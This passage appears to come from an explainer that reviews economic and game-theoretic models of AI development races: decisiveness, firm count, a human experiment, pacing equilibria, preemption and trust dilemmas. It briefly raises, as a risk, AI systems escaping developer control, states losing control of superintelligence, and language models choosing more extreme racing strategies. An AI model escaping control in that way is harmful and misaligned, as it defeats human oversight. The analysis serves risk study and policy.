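In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins, even if its lead is tiny. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck to a race between two states. A state whose score is ahead by L wins with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐᴸ), where m is a number they call decisiveness. Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity. With a lead of 0.5, a state wins 73 per cent of the time if m is 2 and more than 99 per cent of the time if m is 10. As m grows without limit, their model approaches the 2013 one.

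Cutting corners gains little when luck matters a lot, so less decisive races are usually safer. Luck also changes the effect of public information. States compete less when they learn they are far apart and more when they learn they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the reduction in competition is the stronger effect unless the race is highly decisive. In their main example, where enmity is 0.9 and μ is 1.44, public information is more dangerous than private information only when m is above 6. The difference can't be large once m is very large, because the 2013 formulas give a risk of about 49 per cent with either kind of information at those values of enmity and μ.

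They also drop the assumption that only the winner's precautions affect the risk. If the loser runs dangerous tests too, each state bears only part of the consequences of its own carelessness, and both become less careful. For two teams with no information, μ = 2 and e = 1, the 2013 model gives no risk of disaster. If the loser's precautions counted as much as the winner's, each side would choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster would be 50 per cent.

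Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with historical races, some of which fit better than others. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed the United States that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space, and the Americans sped up, as the model predicts for a close race with public information. Their example of a race with private information is the building of long-range missiles. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States built missiles quickly. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles to its own 40. The model implies that a state that finds it is far ahead should relax, yet the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. Both examples mainly concern speed and spending, and give little evidence of how much safety anyone gave up.

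### An industry split among more companies

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, replace the random capabilities with a budget that each company divides between speed, which makes it more likely to reach AGI first, and safety, which makes AGI less likely to end in catastrophe. If the same total resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

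The model also has a critical number of companies, above which even the company that builds AGI should expect to lose from it instead of gaining, because competition has made AGI so dangerous. The companies race anyway. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) at the University of Chicago that this is because a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had stayed in the race, so it may as well try to win.

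Suppose, for illustration, that AGI has a 60 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every company 200, and otherwise earns its builder 100. Building it is worth −80 on average to the builder (0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 200). But if four other companies will build it anyway, a fifth that drops out has an expected result of −120. If it stays in, it has a one-in-five chance of being the builder, which raises its expected result to −112. All five would be better off if nobody built AGI, but none of them gains by dropping out on its own.

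Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think this may be why some heads of AI companies call for regulation while investing billions in development. A rule that binds everyone would relieve the pressure on each of them. They also find that a company can sometimes make the whole race safer by committing to go slower, because rivals who believe the commitment slow down as well.

Restricting computing power has mixed effects in their model. More resources per company always bring AGI sooner. They make it more dangerous when there are many companies, but can make it safer when there are few, because the companies spend some of the extra resources on safety. A limit on chips would therefore delay AGI, but could make it less safe if there were only two or three developers.

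The effect of a catastrophe's size depends on what the parties are choosing. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, companies race towards an outcome they expect to be bad for them. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players choose when to deploy AGI, and they lose the same amount in a catastrophe whoever deploys first. That loss cancels out when a player compares going first with letting a rival go first, so even a larger catastrophe does not deter anyone. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, by contrast, states choose how safe to make their own systems, and they are at least as careful when a disaster would harm them more. Warnings about catastrophe may therefore persuade a company to spend more on safety without persuading it to wait.

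The effect of adding competitors is also unsettled. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, models players who choose how far to take an unsafe activity that endangers all of them if it passes some unknown threshold. In this model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and further ones make the players less reckless. Someone who wants regulators to block or encourage mergers between AI companies therefore needs to say what an additional company would change. It might bring new talent, as in the 2013 model, or only take a share of the same chips and researchers.

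### An experiment with people

These models assume that the parties calculate their best strategies. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how people behave. They recruited 471 people online and paired them up to play rival technology companies. Of these, 340 finished, and the main statistical analysis covers 338.

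They played the game described earlier, in which an unsafe choice always earned 1.4 points more in a round than a safe one. It also moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1, and the players saw each other's choices after every round. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared them.

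A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race, but the setback did not affect the other player. The chance of a setback was a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development. With a maximum of 60 per cent, for example, a player who chose unsafe development in half the rounds had a 30 per cent risk. Different groups played with maximums of 10, 60 and 90 per cent.

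Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. One was that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. The other was that people's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would predict how they played. The results supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players chose unsafe development 56 per cent of the time at both levels of risk.

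The researchers added the group with a maximum of 10 per cent later, and its players chose unsafe development 64 per cent of the time. Risk may explain this rate, but the groups also differed in other ways, including nationality. South Africans made up 69 per cent of the 10 per cent group, 43 per cent of the 90 per cent group and 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group. In the regressions, which adjust for nationality, sex, age and attitude to risk, the differences in unsafe choices between the groups are not statistically significant.

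The maximum risk may have mattered so little because, under the rules, a player could win by being only slightly faster, which added little risk. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the other player is always safe. A player who is also always safe ties and gets 59 points. A player who makes a single unsafe choice wins the whole prize. Even with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, that player's chance of a setback is only 10 per cent, and they can expect about 99 points.

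### Copying a rival and falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in the data. They had not predicted these patterns, so the results are weaker evidence than a confirmed prediction would be.

The clearest pattern is that people tended to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. In the simpler regression, the odds of an unsafe choice were then about 2.4 times as high (coefficient 0.863, standard error 0.123), enough to raise a 50 per cent chance of choosing unsafe development to 70 per cent. In the fullest regression, the coefficient is 0.607 (p = 0.002) for players who had just chosen safe development themselves. It is only 0.282 (p = 0.057) in the preregistered type of analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others overall. Those differences between pairs probably account for part of the apparent copying.

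The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker, despite the paper's title. In the fullest regression, the coefficient for each step of lead is −0.296 (p = 0.048), so each step further behind raises the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. But this figure applies only when both players were safe in the previous round. Without an adjustment for how the player began the race, the coefficient is −0.238 and no longer significant (p = 0.113). In the simpler regression it is +0.106, which would mean that players who were ahead took slightly more risks, but this is not significant at the 5 per cent level either.

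In the fullest regression, the summed coefficient on a step of lead depends on the previous round. It is +0.170 for a player who has just been unsafe against a safe opponent, and +0.205 after both players were unsafe. One difficulty is that unsafe choices move a player forward, so the players who are ahead are often those who were already willing to take risks.

The rules also gave losing players a reason to be unsafe other than catching up. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, so someone who had given up hope of winning could collect the extra 1.4 points a round at no risk. In reality, a dangerous product can ruin even a company that is behind in AI.

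Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which players imitate successful strategies, such as always being unsafe or copying the opponent's last move. It reproduces the broad differences between the three groups, but it fits best when imitation is almost random. With the best-fitting settings, a player who compares two strategies switches to one that earns 10 points more only about 52 per cent of the time. The results are therefore compatible with strategic imitation, but the model is weak evidence that imitation caused them.

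### From players to companies

The experiment gives some reason to expect that one company's recklessness will encourage another's, even when each bears the consequences of its own accidents. It can't show that competition makes people reckless, because every player had a rival and the prize was always the same. Companies also have boards, regulators and reputations, and they seldom see a competitor's safety decisions as clearly as the players did. They may not behave like people recruited online to play for a few pounds, either. The kind of player also seems to matter. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a follow-up in which AI language models played the same game, found that the models adopted more extreme strategies than people did.

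The experiment differs most from the theory in who suffers from a disaster. In the 2013 model, a team that loses the race still suffers if the winner's AI goes wrong, so it can't protect itself by being careful, as players in the experiment could. Shared risk might make people more reckless, because others would bear part of the harm, or more careful, because they would not want to hurt anyone else. An experimenter could test this by letting one player's setback wipe out both players' earnings. Telling some pairs about their relative capabilities, but not others, would also test whether information is as dangerous as Armstrong and colleagues' formulas imply.

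## Two companies that watch each other and can slow down

Real companies can speed up, slow down or pause at any time in response to their rivals, unlike the teams in the 2013 race model. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a September 2026 paper by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, studies when two such companies would hold back without a government forcing them to.

### A safety threshold that keeps rising

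At every moment, each company chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the total progress it has made. If time is measured in years, a company that races for two years and then pauses for one gains 2 units of capability. Safety research and the institutions that deal with AI also improve, which Fudenberg and Koh represent with a safety threshold that rises at a constant rate g, between 0 and 1. If g is 0.5, the threshold rises half as fast as a racing company's capability.

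Only the more capable company affects the risk. There is no danger while its capability is at or below the safety threshold. Above the threshold, both companies face the same hazard, or chance per year, of a disaster that ends their profits for good. The hazard may grow as the leading company's capability rises further above the threshold. Pausing does not remove the hazard at once, because existing models stay dangerous until the threshold rises to their level.

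A company's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both companies' profits grow at α − β a year when both race. Each company discounts future profits at a rate r.

### When pacing is an equilibrium

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. Under the racing strategy, a company goes at full speed whatever happens. Under the pacing strategy, two companies that are level race until they reach the threshold and then advance at the rate g, staying exactly on it. If they are slightly above it, they pause. When one company is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader does whatever is best for itself given that the follower is racing.

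Suppose the companies start level at the threshold, each earning 1 a year. If both pace forever, they run no risk and their profits grow at g(α − β), so each company is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)). If both race forever under a constant hazard λ, their profits grow at α − β but could end at any time, and each is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ). Pacing is worth at least as much to the pair when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

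The right-hand side is the extra growth from racing. With g = 0.5 and α − β = 0.1, profits grow by 10 per cent a year if both companies race and 5 per cent if both pace, so together they do at least as well by pacing if the hazard is 5 per cent a year or more. If the hazard rises during the race, the same condition applies to the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would give racing the same value as the rising one.

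This condition compares joint payoffs, and as in the prisoner's dilemma, the plan that is better for both companies need not be an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh therefore work out separately when racing and permanent pacing are each an equilibrium from every starting position. Of these two strategies, only racing is an equilibrium below (1 − g)(α − β). Both are equilibria between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, and only permanent pacing is an equilibrium above (1 − g)α.

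The higher cutoff depends only on α. With α = 0.3, β = 0.2 and r = 0.15, the cutoffs are 5 and 15 per cent a year.

| Hazard per year | Value of each company if both pace | Value of each company if both race | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10 | 12.5 | Racing |
| 8% | 10 | 7.7 | Racing and pacing |
| 20% | 10 | 4 | Pacing |

The lower cutoff is the same as the joint-payoff condition because the companies see each other's progress immediately. If one breaks away from the threshold, the other starts racing at once, so the first gains no useful lead and ends up with the payoff from joint racing. Either company can also guarantee itself at least that payoff by racing forever, whatever its rival does. Pacing therefore lasts only if it is worth at least as much as joint racing.

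The higher cutoff applies to a company whose rival will race regardless. If the company has a small lead, slowing to the threshold's pace costs it (1 − g)α in profit growth, since its own progress slows and its rival's does not, but it avoids the hazard until the rival catches up. Above the cutoff, slowing down is worthwhile even though the rival keeps racing. A company that is level with its rival cannot lower the risk alone, but it can drop back, which gives the rival, now in the lead, a reason to slow down.

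At a hazard of 8 per cent, the companies are in much the same position as in the trust dilemma. If they end up racing, the chance of disaster within ten years is 55 per cent. At a hazard of 3 per cent, that chance is still 26 per cent, but racing is the better plan for both companies. Trust between them would not change this, because in the model they lose only their profits in a disaster. Companies that also cared about the harm to everyone else would slow down at lower levels of risk.

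Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs. If g were 0.8 in the example, they would be 2 and 6 per cent. Raising β from 0.2 to 0.25, which means fiercer rivalry, halves the lower cutoff to 2.5 per cent and leaves the higher one unchanged. This makes pacing easier to sustain, because racing together is worth less to companies that take more of each other's profits.

### Why a leader would let its rival catch up

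The leading company gives up a valuable advantage if it slows down. But only the leader can reduce the risk, and if the follower will also slow down once it catches up, the leader gets permanent safety in exchange.

Suppose that in the example, with a hazard of 8 per cent, the leader is at the threshold and ahead of the follower by half a year's racing. If the leader slows to the threshold's pace, the follower catches up in a year. If both companies then keep to that pace, the leader's position is worth 9.1 times its current annual profit, compared with 7.7 times if it races forever. But if the follower kept racing after catching up, slowing down would be worth only 7.2 times, so the leader would not do it. The leader's choice therefore depends on what it expects the follower to do after catching up.

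With these numbers, a leader more than about a year and a half ahead would rather keep racing than let the follower catch up. Two companies that are level would also give up on pausing if safety needed more than about 2.3 years to catch up with them, because they would lose too much growth while waiting and face the hazard throughout. Companies that follow the pacing strategy may therefore race forever if they start too far apart or too far beyond the threshold.

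Cooperation need not be safe, either. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when a company's profits grow fast enough, some equilibria give both companies higher payoffs than pacing does, because they can take turns at risky development. The example with a hazard of 8 per cent meets their conditions. A regulator who saw two companies cooperating could not conclude that they were staying within the threshold.

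### Progress that rivals cannot see

In a second version of the model, each company keeps an advance internal for L years before the advance becomes visible, earns profits and creates risk. A company can therefore race in secret while its rival paces, and it will be (1 − g)L ahead when the rival finds out. The rival can then start racing too, but it never closes the gap because both have the same top speed.

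Pacing fails with any lag below the lower cutoff, survives only a short enough lag between the two cutoffs, and can survive any lag above the higher one. In the example, the longest lag that permits pacing is about 3.1 years at a hazard of 8 per cent, 1 year at 6 per cent and 6 months at 5.5 per cent. Secrecy therefore does the most damage when pacing is only slightly better than racing. These lags would be shorter in a faster industry. If growth, discounting and the hazard all ran ten times as fast, the 3.1-year lag would fall to less than four months.

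Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance by letting in outside evaluators. Their model may understate this benefit because it assumes that unreleased AI systems are harmless. A system that could escape its developer's control before release would endanger both companies while the rival knew nothing about it.

When stopping is permanent, faster detection does not always help. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two companies that each choose when to abandon development for good. If each company immediately sees the other stop, neither goes beyond the point where it would stop even if it believed its rival would advance no further. In one of their examples, where the hazard starts at 20 per cent a year and rises steadily, that point comes after about 3.5 years. A company whose rival had never started development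 would stop after about 1.9 years.

If news of a stop arrives very slowly, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium, because the company that stops first falls behind and remains in danger. Faster news rules out this equilibrium, but each company would still prefer to stop second. When each also suspects that the other may never stop, a moderate improvement in monitoring can make an early stop harder to arrange, because a company loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped. A larger improvement makes an early stop possible again, because the rival soon learns of it and follows. In the model where companies can resume development at any time, getting the news sooner never makes pacing harder.

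### The "suicide region"

David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first released in December 2025, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. Two players are close to being able to deploy AGI, and one of them will do so first. Let V be the value of AGI, π the chance that it is safe, D the loss to each player if it is not, I the cost of deploying it, and S the share of the value that goes to the player who comes second. The expected payoffs are:

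- deploying first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- coming second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The loss from a disaster, (1 − π)D, cancels out, so deploying first is better whenever V is above I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is. But deploying is better than having no AGI only when V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π). Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region, because players there deploy even though they expect to be worse off than with no AGI.

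Suppose the winner takes everything (S = 0), AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, I is 10 and D is 100. The players race to deploy once AGI is worth 12.5, although deployment is not worthwhile until AGI is worth 37.5. If AGI is worth 20, the player who deploys first expects to lose 14 and the player who comes second expects to lose 20. If D rises to 1,000, the expected losses become 194 and 200, so going first is still better by 6.

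Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. If each side can retaliate, a side that holds back survives and loses nothing. A first strike is then worthwhile only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where π is now the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before they can be used. With the same numbers, this threshold is 37.5 when D is 100 and 262.5 when D is 1,000, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent. But the contrast depends on what each side expects. A nuclear state that was sure its enemy was about to strike would not expect to survive by waiting, so the damage from war would deter it less.

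The two models disagree mainly because Tan assumes that one player's waiting does not change the chance of a disaster. If one player holds back, the other deploys the same system with the same risk. Yet in Tan's model, more time spent on safety research makes AGI more likely to be safe. If holding back led the rival to wait too, and the extra research raised the chance of safe AGI from 80 to 90 per cent, then with D at 100 the expected loss from holding back would fall from 20 to 10. Holding back would then be a better choice than deploying first, which has an expected loss of 14.

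D affects the choice to wait in proportion to how much waiting changes the risk. In this example, waiting is better once D is above 60 if it reduces the risk by ten percentage points, or above 600 if the reduction is only one point. For a disaster as large as human extinction, even a slight reduction in risk would outweigh the advantage of going first. But Tan shows that a player who thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's has an additional reason to deploy first, and that this reason grows with D.

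In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader that slows down lowers the risk immediately, and the follower may then slow down too. But if two companies are level and one will race whatever happens, the model gives much the same result as Tan's, because the other company cannot lower the risk by slowing down. Whether a rival would respond to restraint is partly a question of fact. Tan takes the opponent's acceleration as given because the race is already under way. That assumption fits the last days before a deployment better than the years before it.

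The disagreement affects what to expect from a "warning shot", a serious accident that falls short of catastrophe. Tan predicts that such an accident would slow the race only if it led governments to change the payoffs. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, an accident that raised both companies' estimate of the hazard from 3 to 8 per cent would make pacing possible, though the companies might still race. An estimate of 20 per cent would rule out the racing equilibrium.

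Tan's main remedies are to make a company forfeit a large bond if it deploys unsafe AGI, and to give the loser of the race a share of the prize. In the example where each player loses 100 in a disaster, the loser of the race would have to receive 40 per cent of the prize for the race to begin only when deployment was worthwhile for the two players together. A bond would have to be worth 200, twice each player's loss, to have the same effect, and Tan accepts that nobody could post such a bond against a global catastrophe.

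### How much of the pressure comes from the prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) tries to measure how much of the pressure to race comes from the wish to win. In the model, three companies each choose what share of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the companies race, this period lasts 18 months and has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. If they follow a common rule chosen to maximize their joint payoff, it lasts 69 months and the chance is 6 per cent. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not estimates from data.

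Gan asks how much a month's delay would have to reduce the total hazard before a racing company accepted it. The answer is 8.3 percentage points, which Gan divides into three parts:

- **Discounting** accounts for 0.25 points, because later profits are worth less.
- **Harm to others** adds 0.50. Each company counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed creates, so it demands three times as large a reduction before it will wait.
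- **The contest for the prize** adds 7.5. A lead of one year multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5.

The last figure is less informative than it looks, because Gan assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research and then set the strength of the contest so that the model produced that share. The 7.5 points are therefore whatever discounting and harm to others don't explain. If each company had to count all the hazard it created, the contest would add only 2.5 points. The other 5 arise because companies both compete for a prize and ignore most of the danger to others.

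For the same reason, the contest's share of the extra risk from racing depends on which force one removes first. It also depends on how dangerous AI is.

| | Racing has a 75% chance of catastrophe | Racing has a 25% chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Chance under the common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Contest's share of the difference, if removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest's share, if removed second | 39% | 20% |
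| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

Both forces seem to matter in this model, but it isn't safe to conclude that the contest matters more. In the more dangerous case, either policy alone would still greatly reduce the risk, from 75 per cent to 12 per cent if the contest were removed, or to 33 per cent if companies had to take into account all the hazard they create.

Gan also finds that restraint by one company achieves little. If one of the three slows to the pace of the common rule, the others reduce their research from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power, and the risk falls only to 57 per cent. But each company in this model keeps the same level of research throughout, so none can offer to slow down for as long as the others do. The result is therefore not evidence against the kind of pacing that Fudenberg and Koh describe, which depends on companies responding to each other.

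### What two companies leave out

Adding companies makes restraint harder in some models. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two racing companies, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four. Fudenberg and Koh's limit on how far companies go before stopping for good also holds for more than two companies, but only if every company sees immediately when another stops. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that adding a cautious competitor, in the form of a public project, can improve the outcome in some circumstances.

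Companies may also hold back for reasons other than mutual restraint. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that a company may delay deployment to learn from a rival's experience, which can lead to too little deployment from the companies' point of view. They also find that a race to the bottom becomes more likely as the companies' technologies become more similar.

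The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model know where the safety threshold is and how dangerous it is to pass, whereas real companies disagree about both. If one company believed the hazard was 8 per cent and the other believed it was 3 per cent, the second would expect to gain by racing, and pacing would fail even if each could see everything the other did. The companies in the model also do no safety research themselves, since the threshold rises at the same rate whatever they choose.

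The pacing strategy needs no formal agreement, but real companies would probably want one that specified what would start and end a pause. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, warns that such an agreement between competitors might violate antitrust law. It would also be difficult to verify.

Even if two companies slowed down together, a foreign rival might not. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that learns partly by copying the leader. The follower starts six months behind, but would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, because there is less to copy as the gap closes. The companies' top speed never changes in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but in Gan's, computing power doubles every six months, even during a pause. After a two-year pause by both sides, the capability gap would be the same, but a follower that secretly resumed work could close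 it in 5.7 months.

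## Two states choosing whether to race or pause

A government could pause every AI company on its territory, but not the companies of a rival state. Many people in American politics conclude that a pause would be irrational, because China would carry on and win. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, quotes two versions of this argument. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that any government worried enough to sign a treaty on superintelligence would also realise that a lead of months could be permanent, so each side would have a reason to break the treaty and would expect the other to do the same. Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that nuclear deterrence is a poor comparison, because a state can build nuclear weapons without firing them, whereas building a superintelligence and using it are the same act. A state that had paused would therefore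 have nothing to retaliate with.

If this is right, the race is a prisoner's dilemma.

### Dangers for the state that wins

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts two assumptions behind the case for racing: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally to survive. It argues that a state that believes both should fear its own project to build superintelligence.

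One danger of racing is war, because a rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack before the project is finished. The racing state is safe only if the rival does not understand what is at stake, does not know how advanced the project is, or thinks it can still win. But a rival that does not understand the stakes is not racing, and a project that needs enormous data centres is hard to hide. A rival that thinks it can win must be close behind, which leaves the leader no time to spare for safety.

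The state could also lose control of its AI. Rivals could copy, steal from or attack a project that advanced gradually, so a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden jump in capability. Methods of control are most likely to fail during such a jump, and losing control would be most dangerous with a system able to defeat any army. Even if the state kept control, the few people in charge of the system could dominate their own country, so the United States might lose its democracy even if it beat China.

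Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. They give each state a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival will do the same. They infer that verification could be good enough even if it is far from perfect.

### The payoff that decides the game

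The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma differ only in that a state in the first would rather race alone than have both sides pause, while a state in the second would rather both sides paused. Showing that a race would be disastrous for both does not establish a trust dilemma, because that is also true in a prisoner's dilemma. The dangers in *The Manhattan Trap* matter because they also threaten a state that races alone.

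In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum change the payoffs one at a time. Each row below lists a state's payoffs in the four possible situations.

| | Both pause | It races alone | Both race | It pauses alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A race is more dangerous than that | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| The winner's prize is less certain | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
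| Cooperation brings further benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The second row is still a prisoner's dilemma. In the third, racing leaves a state no worse off if its rival pauses and better off if its rival races, so racing remains the safer choice. Only the last row is a trust dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to take only the order of the numbers seriously. They could have reached a trust dilemma sooner, since dangers such as misaligned AI would also lower the payoff from racing alone.

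The LessWrong post calculates the probability of disaster at which the change happens. Suppose that winning is worth 1, losing is worth −1, a disaster is worth −9 to both sides, and a mutual pause is worth 0. If the winner's AI has a chance q of causing disaster, racing alone is worth (1 − q) − 9q, or 1 − 10q. This is better than a mutual pause only if q is below 10 per cent. In general, the cutoff is 1/(1 + d), where d is the loss from a disaster divided by the gain from winning. Ash thought that the risk would have to be well above 50 per cent for deterrence to work, but *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* points out that the cutoff is that high only if the loss from a disaster is no larger than the gain from winning.

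This formula does not include how bad it would be to lose, but that does affect how much trust a state needs. If q is 20 per cent in the example, a state should pause if it thinks its rival is more than 44 per cent likely to pause. If losing were five times as bad, that threshold would rise to 71 per cent. The 11 per cent in Katzke and Futerman's example therefore depends on numbers that nobody has measured.

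### A model with four outcomes

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Edward Roussel and six colleagues let one state be ahead of the other. A state that pauses makes its AI completely safe. A state that races adds 0.15 to its capability, but its AI has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins. The model has four other quantities:

- **The capability gap**, Δ, is the leader's advantage before either state makes its choice.
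- **The winner's advantage**, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − W.
- **The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence**, C, falls on both states, so each gets −C in a catastrophe.
- **Technological uncertainty**, σ, determines how easily luck can overturn a lead. A state that is ahead by L after both choices wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−L/σ)).

Suppose the states are level, the winner takes everything (W = 1) and σ is 0.1. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely, which is worth 0.5. A state that races alone wins 82 per cent of the time, for an expected payoff of 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). If the rival pauses, pausing is better when C is above 1.59, but if the rival races, it is better only when C is above 8.86. A state that pauses alone gives up most of its chance of winning, and it cuts the chance of catastrophe only from 15 to 12 per cent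 because the rival usually wins.

| C | Both pause | It races alone | Both race | It pauses alone | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Both race |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.18 | −0.31 | Both pause or both race |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Both pause |

The fourth outcome, in which only the leader pauses, requires a larger gap. If Δ is 0.2, the leader stays ahead even when it pauses and its rival races, and it will usually win. When C is between 1.35 and 3.56, the leader prefers to pause whatever its rival does, while the follower still prefers to race for a chance of overtaking. Below that range both race, and above it both pause. If σ is 0.1 and the gap is more than about 0.13, the outcome doesn't depend on trust at any value of C.

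Roussel and colleagues find that a smaller prize and more uncertainty both make a pause easier to sustain. Their formulas give the following boundaries when neither state is ahead.

| | Both pausing is stable if C is above | Both racing is stable if C is below |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| Smaller prize (W = 0.7) | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| More uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.76 | 2.16 |

The paper describes σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in its formulas one state always builds it, even if both pause. A mutual pause in the model is therefore closer to a slow and perfectly safe race than to a moratorium. If a pause meant that nobody built superintelligence, and each state valued that outcome at 0.25 instead of 0.5, a mutual pause would be stable only if C were above 3.6, rather than above 1.59.

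### A chosen risk and a choice of two speeds

Roussel and colleagues base the 15 per cent on surveys of AI researchers. Median estimates of the chance of human extinction were often around 5 per cent, but between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of disasters as bad as that. These figures concern the danger of advanced AI in general, whereas the model requires the difference in danger between racing and pausing. The model assumes that pausing removes the danger altogether.

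The risk figure also determines how much speed a state gains by racing, so lowering it to 5 per cent makes racing slower as well as safer and moves the two boundaries to 2.93 and 5.16. If the risk fell to 5 per cent but the gain in speed stayed the same, the boundaries would be 6.77 and 32.1. A government that thought the risk was 5 per cent might therefore refuse a pause that looked rational to one that thought it was 15 per cent.

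Allowing states only two speeds also matters. Suppose C is 2 and the two states are level. A state that races while the other pauses can expect 0.45, less than the 0.50 from a mutual pause, so neither gains by racing. But a state that could take a smaller shortcut, with a 5 per cent risk and a third of the gain in speed, could expect 0.53. Both states would then have a reason to cheat a little, which is also harder to detect than racing. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a third option might change their results.

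### The time before AGI arrives

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), uses a simpler model and then adds time to it. Two equal countries each choose to develop AGI at a baseline or an accelerated speed. The first to succeed receives A and the other receives B. If they choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first, but a country at baseline speed has only a chance x of beating one that accelerates. If either accelerates, both lose c.

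A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c, and a trust dilemma if it is smaller. With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, the gain is 16, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma if c is 10 and a trust dilemma if c is 20.

If the rival is already accelerating, both countries will suffer c in any case, so it is always better to accelerate too. Both racing therefore remains an equilibrium however large c is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches its bleak result in the same way. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, by contrast, a state that pauses alone reduces the danger slightly, so a large enough harm can rule out a race.

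Abraham and colleagues then suppose that AGI might arrive in any of a series of rounds, and that both countries earn returns from ordinary AI until it does. Each country stays at baseline until the other accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. A country that accelerates first gets only one round's head start. If the ordinary returns are the same at either speed, the head start is worth 16 times the chance that AGI arrives in that round. With a cost of 10, restraint holds if that chance is 10 per cent, because the head start is worth only 1.6, but fails if it is 70 per cent, because the head start is then worth 11.2.

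A round in this model is the time one country takes to notice what the other is doing. Restraint will be harder to sustain if governments believe AGI is near, and easier if they can detect each other's actions faster. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that risks that accumulate over time could also create conditions for cooperation.

Ordinary returns can make restraint harder if accelerating brings better products sooner. Suppose each country must choose one speed and keep to it, and the cost is 20. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, a country will abandon restraint if accelerating alone earns it more than 0.44 extra a round. If the chance is 50 per cent, the threshold rises to 4. Restraint is harder here when AGI is further off, because the extra profits last longer.

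### How large the prize is, and whether China is racing

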